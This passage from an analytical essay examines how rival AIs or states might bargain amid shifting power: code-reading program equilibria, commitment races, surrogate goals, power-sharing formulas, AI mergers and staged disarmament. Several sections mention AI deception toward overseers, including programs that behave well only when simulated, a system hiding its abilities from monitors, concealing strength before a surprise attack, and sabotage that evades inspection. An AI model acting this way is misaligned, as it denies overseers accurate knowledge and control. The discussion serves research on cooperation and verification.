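Requiring identical code is also far too strict. If one side renamed a variable, the two programs would defect against each other even though they work the same way. Programs that rivals wrote separately would almost never match. The problem is worse for trained networks. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that reordering a network's internal units changes its list of weights but not what it does.

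### Proving or simulating what the other program will do

A less strict program would examine the other's behaviour, not how its code is written. Lin and colleagues describe FairBot, which Barasz and co-authors introduced in 2014. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the program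 will cooperate.

Real computers can't search for a proof forever, so Critch studied versions that stop after a fixed amount of searching, including DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). Two DupocBots can sustain cooperation in the same way. But no method can predict what every possible program will do, so a program that requires proof will defect against some partners that would have cooperated. It would also fail to establish cooperation with a large neural network, whose behavior inspectors can at best estimate.

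*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that doesn't rely on proofs. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Without ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both sides cooperate. A program that always defects earns only 1.2 on average (5 in a twentieth of cases and 1 in the rest). With the payoffs above, defecting some of the time doesn't raise a program's average payoff either, unless ε is more than a third.

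This version could cooperate with a program that another team had written in another language. But it is easy to fool if the other program can tell when it is being simulated. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, warn that such a program could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real interaction. Claude's recognition of the blackmail test raises the same worry. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs that simulate each other also can't reach every bargain that Tennenholtz's approach allows unless they share a source of random numbers.

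### The machine that runs the programs

All of these results assume that the code each side reads is the code that then runs. Tennenholtz ensures this by running both programs on a shared device, which therefore serves partly as a guarantee.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program has to be reliable only for a moment. In a power shift, it has to remain reliable after the rising side has gained a reason to override it. In the earlier example, an equal split is worth 5 to the rising side next year, but by then fighting would bring it 7.2. The program would have to keep control of the rising side's conduct even though that side would gain 2.2 by overriding it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists later modification of the code among the known difficulties with program equilibrium.

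A secure enclave could serve as the shared device. Schlegel and Sun cite a measurement that running AI models in an enclave on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows them by no more than 7 percent. They also cite successful attacks on enclaves that observe timing and memory use.

Blockchains offer practical experience with programs that hold real money. A blockchain is a network of computers that jointly keeps a record and runs programs, called smart contracts, that no single participant is supposed to control. But some operators still decide the order of transactions. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how these operators can simulate other people's pending transactions and insert their own just before or after them for profit. It also mentions a $20 million loss in one case where somebody exploited lopsided payoffs in such commitments.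 A shared device that two great powers relied on would attract much more effort to exploit it. It could also enforce only what passes through it, such as payments or access to computing power, so it would not bind either side's army.

### Revealing a secret only to a program that won't exploit it

Reading code might also help with private information, Fearon's other cause of war. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt a standard model of two countries in a dispute over territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war does 0.1 of damage to each country, and country 2's army has a 70 percent chance of winning if it is strong and a 30 percent chance if it is weak. Country 1 doesn't know which it is. Offering country 2 a share of 0.6 would keep the peace either way. Offering 0.2 would leave country 1 with 0.8, but only a weak country 2 would accept. Country 1 does better on average with the low offer if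 it thinks the chance of a strong army is below two in three, but that offer leads to war whenever the army is strong.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would learn which of two places holds its army's weak point. Country 1 won't attack at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack if it knew the place. So country 2 may keep the inspectors out and accept the war.

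If the countries use programs that read each other, country 2 could submit a program that reveals everything only if country 1's program is bound to an agreed division and to not exploiting the weak point. An agreement that gave a strong country 2 a share of 0.7 would leave both countries better off than a war, which is worth 0.6 to country 2 and 0.2 to country 1.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any outcome the players could jointly bring about is stable under some set of programs, provided it gives each player, on average, at least what that player could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. This includes the outcomes that leave no mutual gain unused. If every player submitted the agreed program, the programs share their private information and carry out the agreement. If one player submitted a different program, the others' programs punish that player and reveal nothing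 to it.

The assumptions are demanding. Commitments must bind completely. Players may withhold private information but can't misrepresent it, for example by passing off a weak army as a strong one. They must start from the same estimate of how likely each secret is and trust a common source of random numbers. They must also agree on one of many possible targets, though each would prefer a different one.

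DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a simulation-based version that does not need identical code. A party that cheats can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff available to anyone in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff when ε is 1 percent. Two firms haggling over a price could ignore a gain that small, but it might be a serious temptation if the largest payoff were a decisive advantage.

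Showing a rival your code may reveal secrets you wanted to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the two AI systems in a sealed machine like the one for inspections, where they would read each other and report only the agreed outputs. Schlegel and Sun similarly propose that an AI agent examine a secret inside an enclave that erases it if the parties reach no deal. People can't credibly promise to forget a secret, and an AI system could do so only if nobody had kept another copy of what it saw.

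DiGiovanni and Clifton regard their framework as an ideal that no current institution or AI system meets. They doubt that agents from separate developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it together.

### Experiments with language models

In a 2013 tournament, programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing it proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave a dozen models 239 short strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the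 code with a random string. That accuracy is impressive for short textbook strategies, but an error rate of about one in eight would be far too high for an arms treaty.

Agents running Kimi K2, an open-weight model, then wrote programs to play each other. Some were told to maximise their score, some to do so without exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs played ten matches of ten rounds each, and between matches the agents could study each other's last program and rewrite their own. The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often but gained only moderately from the cooperative ones.

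Over successive matches the programs relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on the record of earlier moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple strategies that copied the opponent's moves. Repeated meetings can sustain cooperation without code-reading, so this is weak evidence for program equilibrium. When the researchers simulated the three types competing over many generations, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers took over. The researchers' computer ran each program exactly as written, so nobody could break a commitment during a match.

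Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write a program in response to the other player's code, test it and improve it. In one game, each player gained 11 from the best joint choice and lost 30 from one kind of mismatch. The agents found the best choice almost at once. In a harder task, gathering food together on a grid, their results were unstable. Both players always wanted the same outcome in these games, so there was no contract to break or enforce. The experiment is evidence that models can coordinate through code, which rivals would also need to do, but it doesn't test whether models keep agreements when they could gain by breaking them.

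The closest thing to a real contract is in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of the same model cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each holds mainly one colour and often needs the other to pay for some steps. When the models only promised to pay later, an average of 32 percent of the payments failed. The rate ranged from 1 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent with the smaller Qwen model. Some payments may have failed because a model had run out of chips.

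The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract first. In the most effective type, a separate model turned the deal into a structured list of payments, and the game carried them out automatically. Any player that couldn't pay scored zero. The joint score over six models and 80 boards rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games, compared with 61 percent without a contract. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and the separate model interpreted it at every turn, both reached the goal in only 46 percent of games. The players seem to have assumed that a vague contract covered everything they needed, so they stopped trading.

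The experimenters alone enforced the contracts, so the 12-point gain measures how well models can write contracts when something else makes them binding. On unequal boards, contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent, but the stronger player had no significant gain. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models overlooked deals that would have benefited both players. A rising power that expected the same result would have little reason to submit a program.

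Enforcement may be more necessary for more capable models. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports that, in one comparison, language models that reasoned better defected more readily in one-shot dilemmas.

### Locking in demands that conflict

A party that can bind itself to a fair deal can also bind itself to an unfair one, or to a threat it would otherwise have no reason to carry out. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verification takes time, each may lock in its demand before seeing that the other has done the same.

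To see why they would risk this, suppose the resource is worth 100. If only one side locks in, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If neither does, they split evenly. If both do, they fight and end up with 30 each. A side does better by locking in if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to do so. The only equilibrium in which both sides use the same strategy is for each to lock in half of the time, so they fight in a quarter of cases. Each side then averages 45, compared with 50 if neither could bind itself.

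Faster verification would prevent the accident but would reward whoever committed first, creating the commitment race that Clifton describes. Sun and colleagues report experiments in which agents learned to propose contracts that kept almost all the gains for the proposer. The researchers expect real agents to compete to be the proposer, for example by flooding a network so that a rival's commitment doesn't arrive.

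Each side could make a conditional demand, insisting on 60 unless the other had locked in something incompatible. The Center explains that this may fail because a rival that knew you would back down could demand more, so you might prefer to stay rigid.

The model divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, before each side knows what the other has committed to, it can partly commit itself, wait and think, or open and close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. In the second, the programs state their demands and what they will do if these conflict. A side might close its channels in the first phase because a rival gains nothing by committing to a demand that the other side won't learn about. If both sides did this, each could commit without knowing the other's commitments. The model leaves out private information and reputation and assumes that every commitment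 is fully believable, so real bargaining would probably be messier.

### Making failure cheaper

If nobody can rule out incompatible demands, the parties might at least agree to fail less destructively. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. If p is the pair of programs they would have used and f is the change, then for every side i and every possible p

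payoff to i under f(p) ≥ payoff to i under p

The formal definition in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also requires that at least one possible outcome become strictly better. The proposal is attractive for rivals because the two sides don't have to agree on what a fair division is.

One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose system A runs a power station that system B might threaten to destroy. A changes its own goals so that it cares about a worthless file and gives in to threats against the file exactly as readily as to threats against the power station. If B would also lose less by destroying the file, it has reason to threaten the file instead. B's bargaining position doesn't change, but if the talks fail, B destroys the file and people keep their electricity.

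The other main example is a renegotiation program. It acts as its owner originally intended unless the other side also uses one and the two end up in conflict. Then each program proposes a less harmful outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. In the Center's illustration, one side demands 50 percent and the other 80 percent of the influence over a jointly built successor. Under their original programs, one side would have set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, each still tries to seize control, but neither uses the device.

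Making conflict milder creates a problem because it makes high demands less risky. In the example of the 100, if renegotiation raises what each side keeps after a clash from 30 to 35, each side risks less by making a high demand.

| | Original conflict | Milder conflict, same behaviour | Milder conflict, after both sides adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each side locks in 60 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
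| How often they clash | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| Average result for each | 45 | 46.25 | 43.3 |

The change helps both sides as long as they behave as before. Once they adjust, both do worse than if they had left the conflict as destructive as it was. The Center recognises this problem and expects a cautious side to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. It is considering a weaker test, which requires that a side's demands not depend on whether the other takes part, and a stricter one, which also requires that they not depend on whether it expects the other to take part. It is unclear how anyone could verify a rival's expectations.

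A surrogate goal may work only if a system adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment. Developers could accidentally prevent this. The Center imagines a company that forbids its AI to change values without human approval. If a war had killed the people who could approve, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody can be consulted. But a system with bad aims could abuse the exception, and a rival's inspectors would have to treat it as a way for the system to rewrite its own promises.

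## Power-sharing formulas

A party that keeps enough power to punish the other side for cheating has less need to trust a program or an inspector. Peace agreements often try to leave both sides in that position. Lebanon's Taif agreement of 1989 enlarged parliament to 108 seats and divided them equally between Christians and Muslims (Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues, 2020, *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)*), so neither community could outvote the other.

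### What sharing power does after a civil war

Hartzell and Hoddie (2019), in *Power Sharing and the Rule of Law*, describe four forms of power-sharing. Political power-sharing gives groups seats and offices in proportion to their size. Military power-sharing merges the armies, gives officers from the weaker side key commands or, rarely, lets that side keep its weapons. Territorial power-sharing creates a federation or self-governing regions. Economic power-sharing divides the wealth the state controls, for instance by giving a region ownership of a natural resource. A government that broke its promises might face ministers who blocked its budget, officers who refused its orders and a region that withheld its revenue. Hartzell and Hoddie expect several forms to work better than one, because if one fails the others still restrain the government.

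Their best-known evidence comes from 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. In a survival analysis of how long peace lasted, Hartzell and Hoddie found that it was more likely to endure the more of the four forms an agreement included. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell 2003) examines 16 agreements that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties carried out those terms completely. Hoddie and Hartzell think this is because leaders who carry out the terms have to give up some of their war aims and confront opponents in their own ranks, which an insincere leader would be less willing to do.

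These are small samples, and rivals who already trusted each other probably agreed to more and carried out more of it, so some of the causation may be reversed. Findings also conflict. Johnson, in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, reports that most scholars consider sharing power in the national government especially unstable, often citing Rwanda, where a coalition agreed in 1993 broke down and genocide followed. But *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* finds that governments shared between ethnic groups keep the peace much better than their reputation suggests.

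Johnson explains some of the disagreement by separating temporary arrangements from permanent ones. A rebel group that expects to lose the next election has reason to go back to war before it gives up its army. In Angola in 1992, the peace process was on schedule until the first round of the presidential election heavily favoured the incumbent, and the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi returned to fighting. Johnson studied 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. Settlements with lasting constitutional guarantees were significantly more likely to end the fighting than those with only a transitional coalition.

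The contrast looks even sharper in Johnson's table of 16 African settlements. All eight settlements with constitutional guarantees ended the conflict for at least five years, and none of the eight transitional ones did. The guarantees can't explain all of the difference, though, because Angola's 2002 agreement, one of the successes, came after Savimbi had been killed and his army beaten.

A permanent guarantee can outlive the balance of power that produced it. Before the Taif agreement, Lebanon gave Christians six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims, a ratio based on the 1932 census. By the time civil war began in 1975, Muslims were probably the majority.

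### How an equal split goes out of date

AI systems could outgrow a formula much faster than religious communities do. Suppose two systems of equal strength agree to split resources 50:50 permanently. One doubles its capability every four months and the other every six. In a year the faster system doubles three times and the slower one twice, so the faster system ends up twice as capable, and the ratio between them keeps doubling every year. If the odds in a conflict follow relative capability, a system r times as capable as its rival wins with probability

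r / (1 + r)

The faster system's odds are therefore 67 percent after one year and 80 percent after two.

The equal split becomes unstable within the first year. If war destroys a fifth of the resources, as in the earlier example, the faster system can expect a share from fighting equal to 0.8 times its chance of winning. That exceeds half once its chance of winning passes 62.5 percent, after about nine months. The slower system can work this out on the first day. In the harsh case of the earlier example, a rise in the faster system's chance of winning to 67 percent within a year is enough to make the slower system attack at once.

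These figures depend on several assumptions, and the table changes one at a time.

| What changes | Faster system's odds after one year | After two years | When the faster system would gain by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 80% | After 9 months |
| Half of the odds depend on armies and factories that stay equal | 58% | 65% | After 19 months |
| Odds follow the square of relative capability | 80% | 94% | After 4 months |
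| Technology leaks, so the slower system is never more than two months behind | 59% | 59% | Never |
| War destroys half of everything | 67% | 80% | Never |

The second row probably fits states better than the first, since their armies and factories don't double every few months. The third row might fit a conflict fought entirely through software, if a moderately better attacker wins nearly every time. Growth rates are also unlikely to stay so far apart for years. If the slower system doubled every six months and the faster one every five, the ratio between them would take 30 months to double instead of 12.

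If leaks always let the slower system copy what the faster one could do three months ago, the equal split is just about safe indefinitely. But the longest safe lag shrinks as progress speeds up, and would be only about six weeks if the faster system doubled every two months.

### Shares that follow strength

An agreement could instead adjust each side's share to match its current odds of winning a fight. The faster system would then have no reason to fight, since it would already be receiving what it could expect to win, without the destruction. But the slower system would get a third of the benefits next year, a fifth the year after and a ninth the year after that. With the same yearly benefits and discount factor as in the earlier example, its share would be worth 1.1 today, compared with 4 from fighting now. Adjusting the shares would therefore remove the faster system's reason to break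 the agreement later but give the slower system a strong reason to attack now.

A better formula gives the slower system a larger share early. In this example, it could take all the benefits for three years, two-thirds in the fourth year, a little under half in the fifth, and then a share that gradually falls to 20%.

| Formula | Worth to the slower system today | Worth to the faster system today | What goes wrong |
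|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 if both keep to it | 5 if both keep to it | The faster system breaks it within a year |
| Shares follow the odds | 1.1 | 8.9 | The slower system does better by fighting now |
| Slower system paid early | 4.8 | 5.2 | Nothing, if the forecast of growth is right |

Each side could expect 4 from fighting now, so both gain from the last formula, and the faster system never does better by breaking it. But the early payments must not make the recipient much stronger, or they would lead into Ethelred's trap.

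The last formula also relies on a forecast, so the parties would want to adjust it to what happened, and somebody would have to measure that. Lebanon has held no official census since 1932, partly because the result would reopen the question of how many seats each group deserves.

Basing shares of power on an index of strength affects what each side wants the measurers to find. If the formula rewards strength, a system has reason to show everything it can do, and it can't easily fake solving a problem the examiners have kept secret. But it also has reason to race ahead, because every gain in capability brings a larger share. If the formula compensates the side falling behind, the faster system gives up less by hiding how quickly it is improving. Hiding ability is much easier than faking it, and Astra has already shown that it can hide ability without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Under either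 formula, a system might also hide its strength to prepare a surprise attack.

The parties could measure computing power instead. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring data centres in a way that discloses only information both sides agreed on beforehand and keeps confidential data inside the building. But computing power is a much poorer guide to strength than capability. A developer with better algorithms can do more with the same chips, so an index based on chips would favour whoever had the best secret algorithm.

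### Renegotiating on a schedule

Regular renegotiation has the same flaw as an index when both sides can see which way power is moving, even though it seems more flexible. If the faster system will be twice as strong next year, agreeing to renegotiate then means the slower system will get a worse deal. Elections had a similar effect in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its 2003 settlement made the leaders of rival armed groups vice-presidents, but only until elections in 2006. One group, the Congolese Rally for Democracy, won less than 5 percent of the vote, and its leaders backed a new rebellion to keep their influence in the east, according to an account Johnson cites.

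Renegotiation is more useful for surprises, such as a breakthrough that neither side predicted. The parties then have to decide what happens if the talks fail. If the old formula continues, the weaker side can refuse any change, and the stronger side may walk out. If the formula lapses, the stronger side can wait for it to lapse.

Burundi's agreements guaranteed the Tutsi minority a minimum share of power regardless of election results. They gave it more seats than its share of the population would have, and required two-thirds of parliament to pass major laws. Two AI parties could likewise agree on a guaranteed minimum and renegotiate everything above it, provided the minimum was small enough for the stronger side to keep honouring it.

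Standing commissions may also help. Fontana and colleagues repeated the analysis in Hartzell and Hoddie's *Crafting Peace* with new data on agreements signed from 1989 to 2016, and found that commissions, which earlier datasets had left out, were important to long-term peace. A commission that met all year could deal with small changes before they added up to a crisis.

### Caps on growth and equal access to new models

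The parties could try to stop power from shifting instead of changing the shares as it shifts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines several ways to do this with AI chips that contain a separate processor, which can prove what the chip is doing and restrict it if necessary.

The most practical option is a cap on what goes into training a model, such as its size or the number of calculations used. But algorithms would keep improving, and a state with more chips could run more AI researchers to improve them further. A cap on the total computing power in data centres would weaken that feedback, and tracking the chip supply would be enough to enforce it. If caps halved the difference in the two systems' growth rates in the example, the equal split would last about 18 months instead of nine.

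A cap on measured capability would address the real problem more directly, but it needs tests that a determined developer can't cheat, which Aarne and Petrie consider very difficult to build. Even with such tests, a state with more chips could run more copies of a model that met the limit.

Equal access would let both sides keep improving. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that would not run a newly trained model until its developer had shared it with the other parties. The developer could share the model through controlled chips, which would let recipients use it privately without being able to extract the weights, and would prevent the developer from revoking access. They think governments are more likely to enforce sharing through ordinary pressure, perhaps with a fair price for access, because automatic enforcement is hard to build without a trusted third party.

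In the example, sharing each new model within three months would keep the equal split safe. That assumes both sides have similar computing power and that the leader shares its best model. The leader might instead share last year's model while using a better one internally, so inspectors would still have to search for hidden systems. The leader might also resent giving away a model it had invested in, a problem Aarne and Petrie recognise when they call such guarantees "a big ask".

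Aarne and Petrie consider a more modest promise, in which the leader keeps its advantage but agrees not to develop anything that would undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The parties can list existing technologies that would do this, such as advanced missile defence, but not those yet to be invented. By the time a new one appeared, the lagging states might be too far behind to insist on a new promise. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that lagging states may prefer to use their bargaining power early.

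### Owning part of the future

Rivals could also divide ownership of future wealth by holding shares in each other's companies, land and AI systems, so that the slower party would profit from the faster one's success. But a party strong enough to win a war could confiscate the shares, so ownership alone does not protect the weaker party.

In the example, the stronger side will eventually be almost certain to win a war, which would then give it nearly everything that survives. It will keep the peace only if its agreed share is at least that large. In the long run, then, the weaker side can keep no more than the fraction that war would destroy. It could keep half, for example, only if war would destroy at least half of everything.

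Ownership can help to deter conquest, because factories and data centres that depend on parts, staff and electricity from both sides would be worth little to a conqueror. This suggests a limit to economic power-sharing between AI systems, because a system that could soon replace the other side's parts and staff would lose less by breaking the agreement.

How long an equal split lasts also depends on what the stronger party wants. A party that already has half of an enormous future may care little about the other half. If the faster system valued resources by their square root, so that four times as much was only twice as good, the split would last 23 months instead of nine. If it valued every additional unit equally, growth would not make it more content with its share, because the prize of a successful war would grow at the same rate as its income.

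### Merging into one successor

All these formulas leave two parties whose relative strength keeps changing. The most radical form of power-sharing would combine the parties into one. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) compares AI systems to companies, which can either trade or merge. Merging avoids much of the haggling and contract enforcement that trade requires, but the owners have to watch managers who may not serve them. Two AI systems could build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then hand over all their information and assets to it. If they built it correctly, it would need no watching. Neither original system would have anything left to fight with, so a power shift between them would no longer matter.

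In the simplest version, each party's goals take the form of a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the party wants them. With U₁ and U₂ for the two functions and a weight λ between 0 and 1, the successor would choose whatever maximises

λU₁ + (1 − λ)U₂

This formula can give one party everything. Suppose both parties want as much as possible of the same resource and λ is 0.52. A unit used for the first party's goal scores 0.52 and a unit used for the second's scores 0.48, so the successor gives the first party the whole resource. The parties could fix this by having the successor maximise λ log x + (1 − λ) log(1 − x), where x is the first party's share. It would then set x equal to λ, the division they wanted.

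Some goals can't be divided. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs, one that succeeds only if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and one that needs the same share for staples. An even division would satisfy neither. A successor that weighted both goals equally would pursue whichever was slightly easier, so the AI with the harder goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but the loser would then want to back out, as with the two rivals for a throne. The successor would therefore need to control all the assets before tossing the coin.

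Dai's other example involves different beliefs. Two AI systems find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs $1. Each system values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination, so on its own it would expect 2.7 units from trying it. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance and expect 1.35 units from trying either. Since that is less than 2, it would try neither, and both systems would have refused the merger.

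Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived what a jointly built machine must do to avoid wasting such opportunities. It must judge how well an action serves each party using that party's own beliefs. It must also shift its priorities over time towards whoever predicted better, by multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine then observed. Suppose the weights start equal, and one party assigns 60 percent to events that the other thinks only 40 percent likely. The weights are 60:40 after one such event, 69:31 after two, and 88:12 after five.

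*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) compares this to settling bets. Both parties accept the rule because each expects its own beliefs to prove right. One of them will later regret it, so the rule works only if neither party can alter the machine by then. Critch also assumes that the parties fully understand their own situation and each other's, an assumption that fails for rivals who keep secrets.

### What the parties would have to check

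Dai expected mergers to be easier to verify than promises, because the parties examine the successor once, while they build it, and don't have to find out what code an existing rival is running. That advantage may be smaller than Dai expected. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* points out that a system can't fully understand another as powerful and complex as itself, whether a rival or its own successor.

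Leskelä notes that merging would suit systems whose goals exist in a compact, explicit form. Today's AI systems are trained networks, and nobody can locate the part that holds their goals, if there is one. Leskelä suggests that advanced systems might later rebuild themselves to be easier to read, because that would make them better partners. If so, the first powerful systems would be the least able to merge when their rivalry began.

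Before giving anything up, both parties would have to verify that the successor pursued the agreed goals and would still do so after modifying itself. They could build it at a site they both monitored, and each could inspect the training data, code and finished weights. They would also have to check for sabotage beforehand, since, as Leskelä warns, a system could secretly change something in its surroundings and then pass inspection because it contained no evidence of the change.

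The handover needs separate checks. Each party would have to transfer its chips, money and data centres, then shut itself down and leave no copy that could still act. A party would probably not gain by keeping a little back. If the two started with equal resources and one hid a tenth of its share, it would face a successor 19 times as strong. Its chance of winning would be about 5 percent, and would stay the same as long as the successor grew equally fast. A hidden copy of the weights would be of little use without chips to run it, but a hidden weapon or a flaw planted in the successor would be far more dangerous.

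An AI system could not merge without the consent of operators who can retrain it or switch it off, because they could keep its assets or undo the merger. The operators would therefore be parties to the deal, and they might not want to give up control of a system they had spent years making correctable.

States can't merge their goals in this way, but they could develop the next generation of AI together. Aarne and Petrie consider a single international project to carry out all frontier AI development. They call it a significant political ask, though they think something like it could grow out of sharing rules or mutual vetoes. Its members would keep their armies, so the state hosting the data centres could seize them.

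Dai also considers minds that can't hand themselves over to a successor but can rewrite themselves. A group of these could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done so. The groups could keep merging until only two remained, and then nobody would be left to act as the third party.

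## Staged disarmament

Rivals who refuse to merge can still agree to shrink their forces. If they do it in steps, as El Salvador's guerrillas did, a side that cheats gains only one step's advantage before the other side stops.

### How large each step can be

Staging works if, at every stage, a party would gain less by cheating than the rest of the agreement is worth to it. In the earlier example, peace gives two sides benefits worth 10 in total, or 5 each if split equally, and war destroys a fifth of the total. Suppose each side has 100 weapons, and its chance of winning a war equals its share of all the weapons left. They agree to destroy 25 each per stage. At each stage, either side could keep its 25 while the other destroys its own, and then attack.

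| Stage | Cheat's weapons | Other side's weapons | Cheat's odds | What attacking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 57% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 | 60% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 67% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| Everything at once | 100 | 0 | 100% | 8 |

Neither side gains by cheating in the first two stages, but a cheater gains a little in the third and a great deal in the fourth. The two sides would therefore stop at 50 weapons each. Every stage is the same size, but 25 extra weapons matter much more against an opponent with none than against one with 75.

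Smaller steps would take them further. Ten steps of 10 are safe down to 20 weapons each, and twenty steps of 5 are safe down to 10. If each side has a weapons left, both are due to destroy s of them, and war destroys a share w of the benefits, cheating gains nothing as long as

s ≤ 2 × w × a

If w is a fifth, each step can remove up to 40 percent of the remaining arms. No number of such steps reaches zero, so the last step needs support from another remedy, such as a guarantor. A war against an unarmed opponent would probably also destroy less than a fifth, which makes attacking at the last step even more tempting.

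The timing of rewards also matters. If a party received 1 of its 5 for signing, the rest of the agreement would be worth only 4 to it, and cheating would benefit it from the first stage onward. A party that is growing stronger should therefore get its rewards late, while a declining party can get them early, as in the power-sharing example.

Hidden weapons give a larger advantage as the declared numbers fall. If one side has secretly kept 10 extra weapons, its chance of winning is 52 percent when each side openly has 100, and 67 percent when each has 10. In this example, the two sides can safely disarm only to about one and a half times the largest stock that either might have hidden. So inspections that are good enough for the first stage may be useless by the last.

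### Eliminating a class of missiles

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites the treaty as an agreement that new methods of verifying missiles made possible.

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Each side had 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles. The two sides had 29 months to cut their longer-range ones to 200 warheads each, and three years to destroy them all. Inspectors checked the declared stocks within the first three months and watched the destruction. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. For up to 13 years, each side could keep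 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants to check what came out.

By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The last stage went smoothly, but both still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so giving up this type didn't leave either defenceless. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

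### Whether the other side can react in time

Like a guarantor, a rival has to react within the breakout time. An agreement therefore has to pass a timing test:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose inspectors visit every month and the other side needs a month to respond. If a cheat starts right after a visit, the other side could take two months to detect the cheating and respond. If the cheat needs a year to gain an advantage that the other side can't undo, the agreement passes with ten months to spare. If it needs three weeks, it will finish about nine days before the inspectors return. Constant monitoring wouldn't fix this, because the response alone takes longer than three weeks. The agreement could pass with weekly visits and a response in less than two weeks.

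Inspectors can also miss cheating. With a breakout time of a year, they make 11 visits early enough for the other side to act. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of exposing the cheating, the chance that all 11 miss it is about 1 in 2,000. If each visit has only a 20 percent chance, the chance that all of them miss it is about 9 percent.

Response time may be the harder part to shorten. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list what a government could do about ambiguous evidence: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, demand that some computers pause, or impose a partial penalty. Each takes time. The United States left the missile treaty five years after its public accusation.

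AI could also shorten the breakout time while an agreement is in force. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third every year. Suppose a hidden group of chips would need a year to train a forbidden model today. If that rate continued and the cheating party kept up with the best methods, the same chips would need four months a year from now and about 40 days a year after that. After about 20 months, training would take less than two months, so monthly inspections with a month to respond would no longer be enough.

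Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations far harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. At the same rate of progress, better algorithms would cancel out a hundredfold delay in a little over four years.

### What AI parties could give up

An agreement to disarm needs something that a party can give up and show that it has given up.

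| What a party gives up | Whether the other side can confirm the loss | How the party could recover |
|---|---|---|
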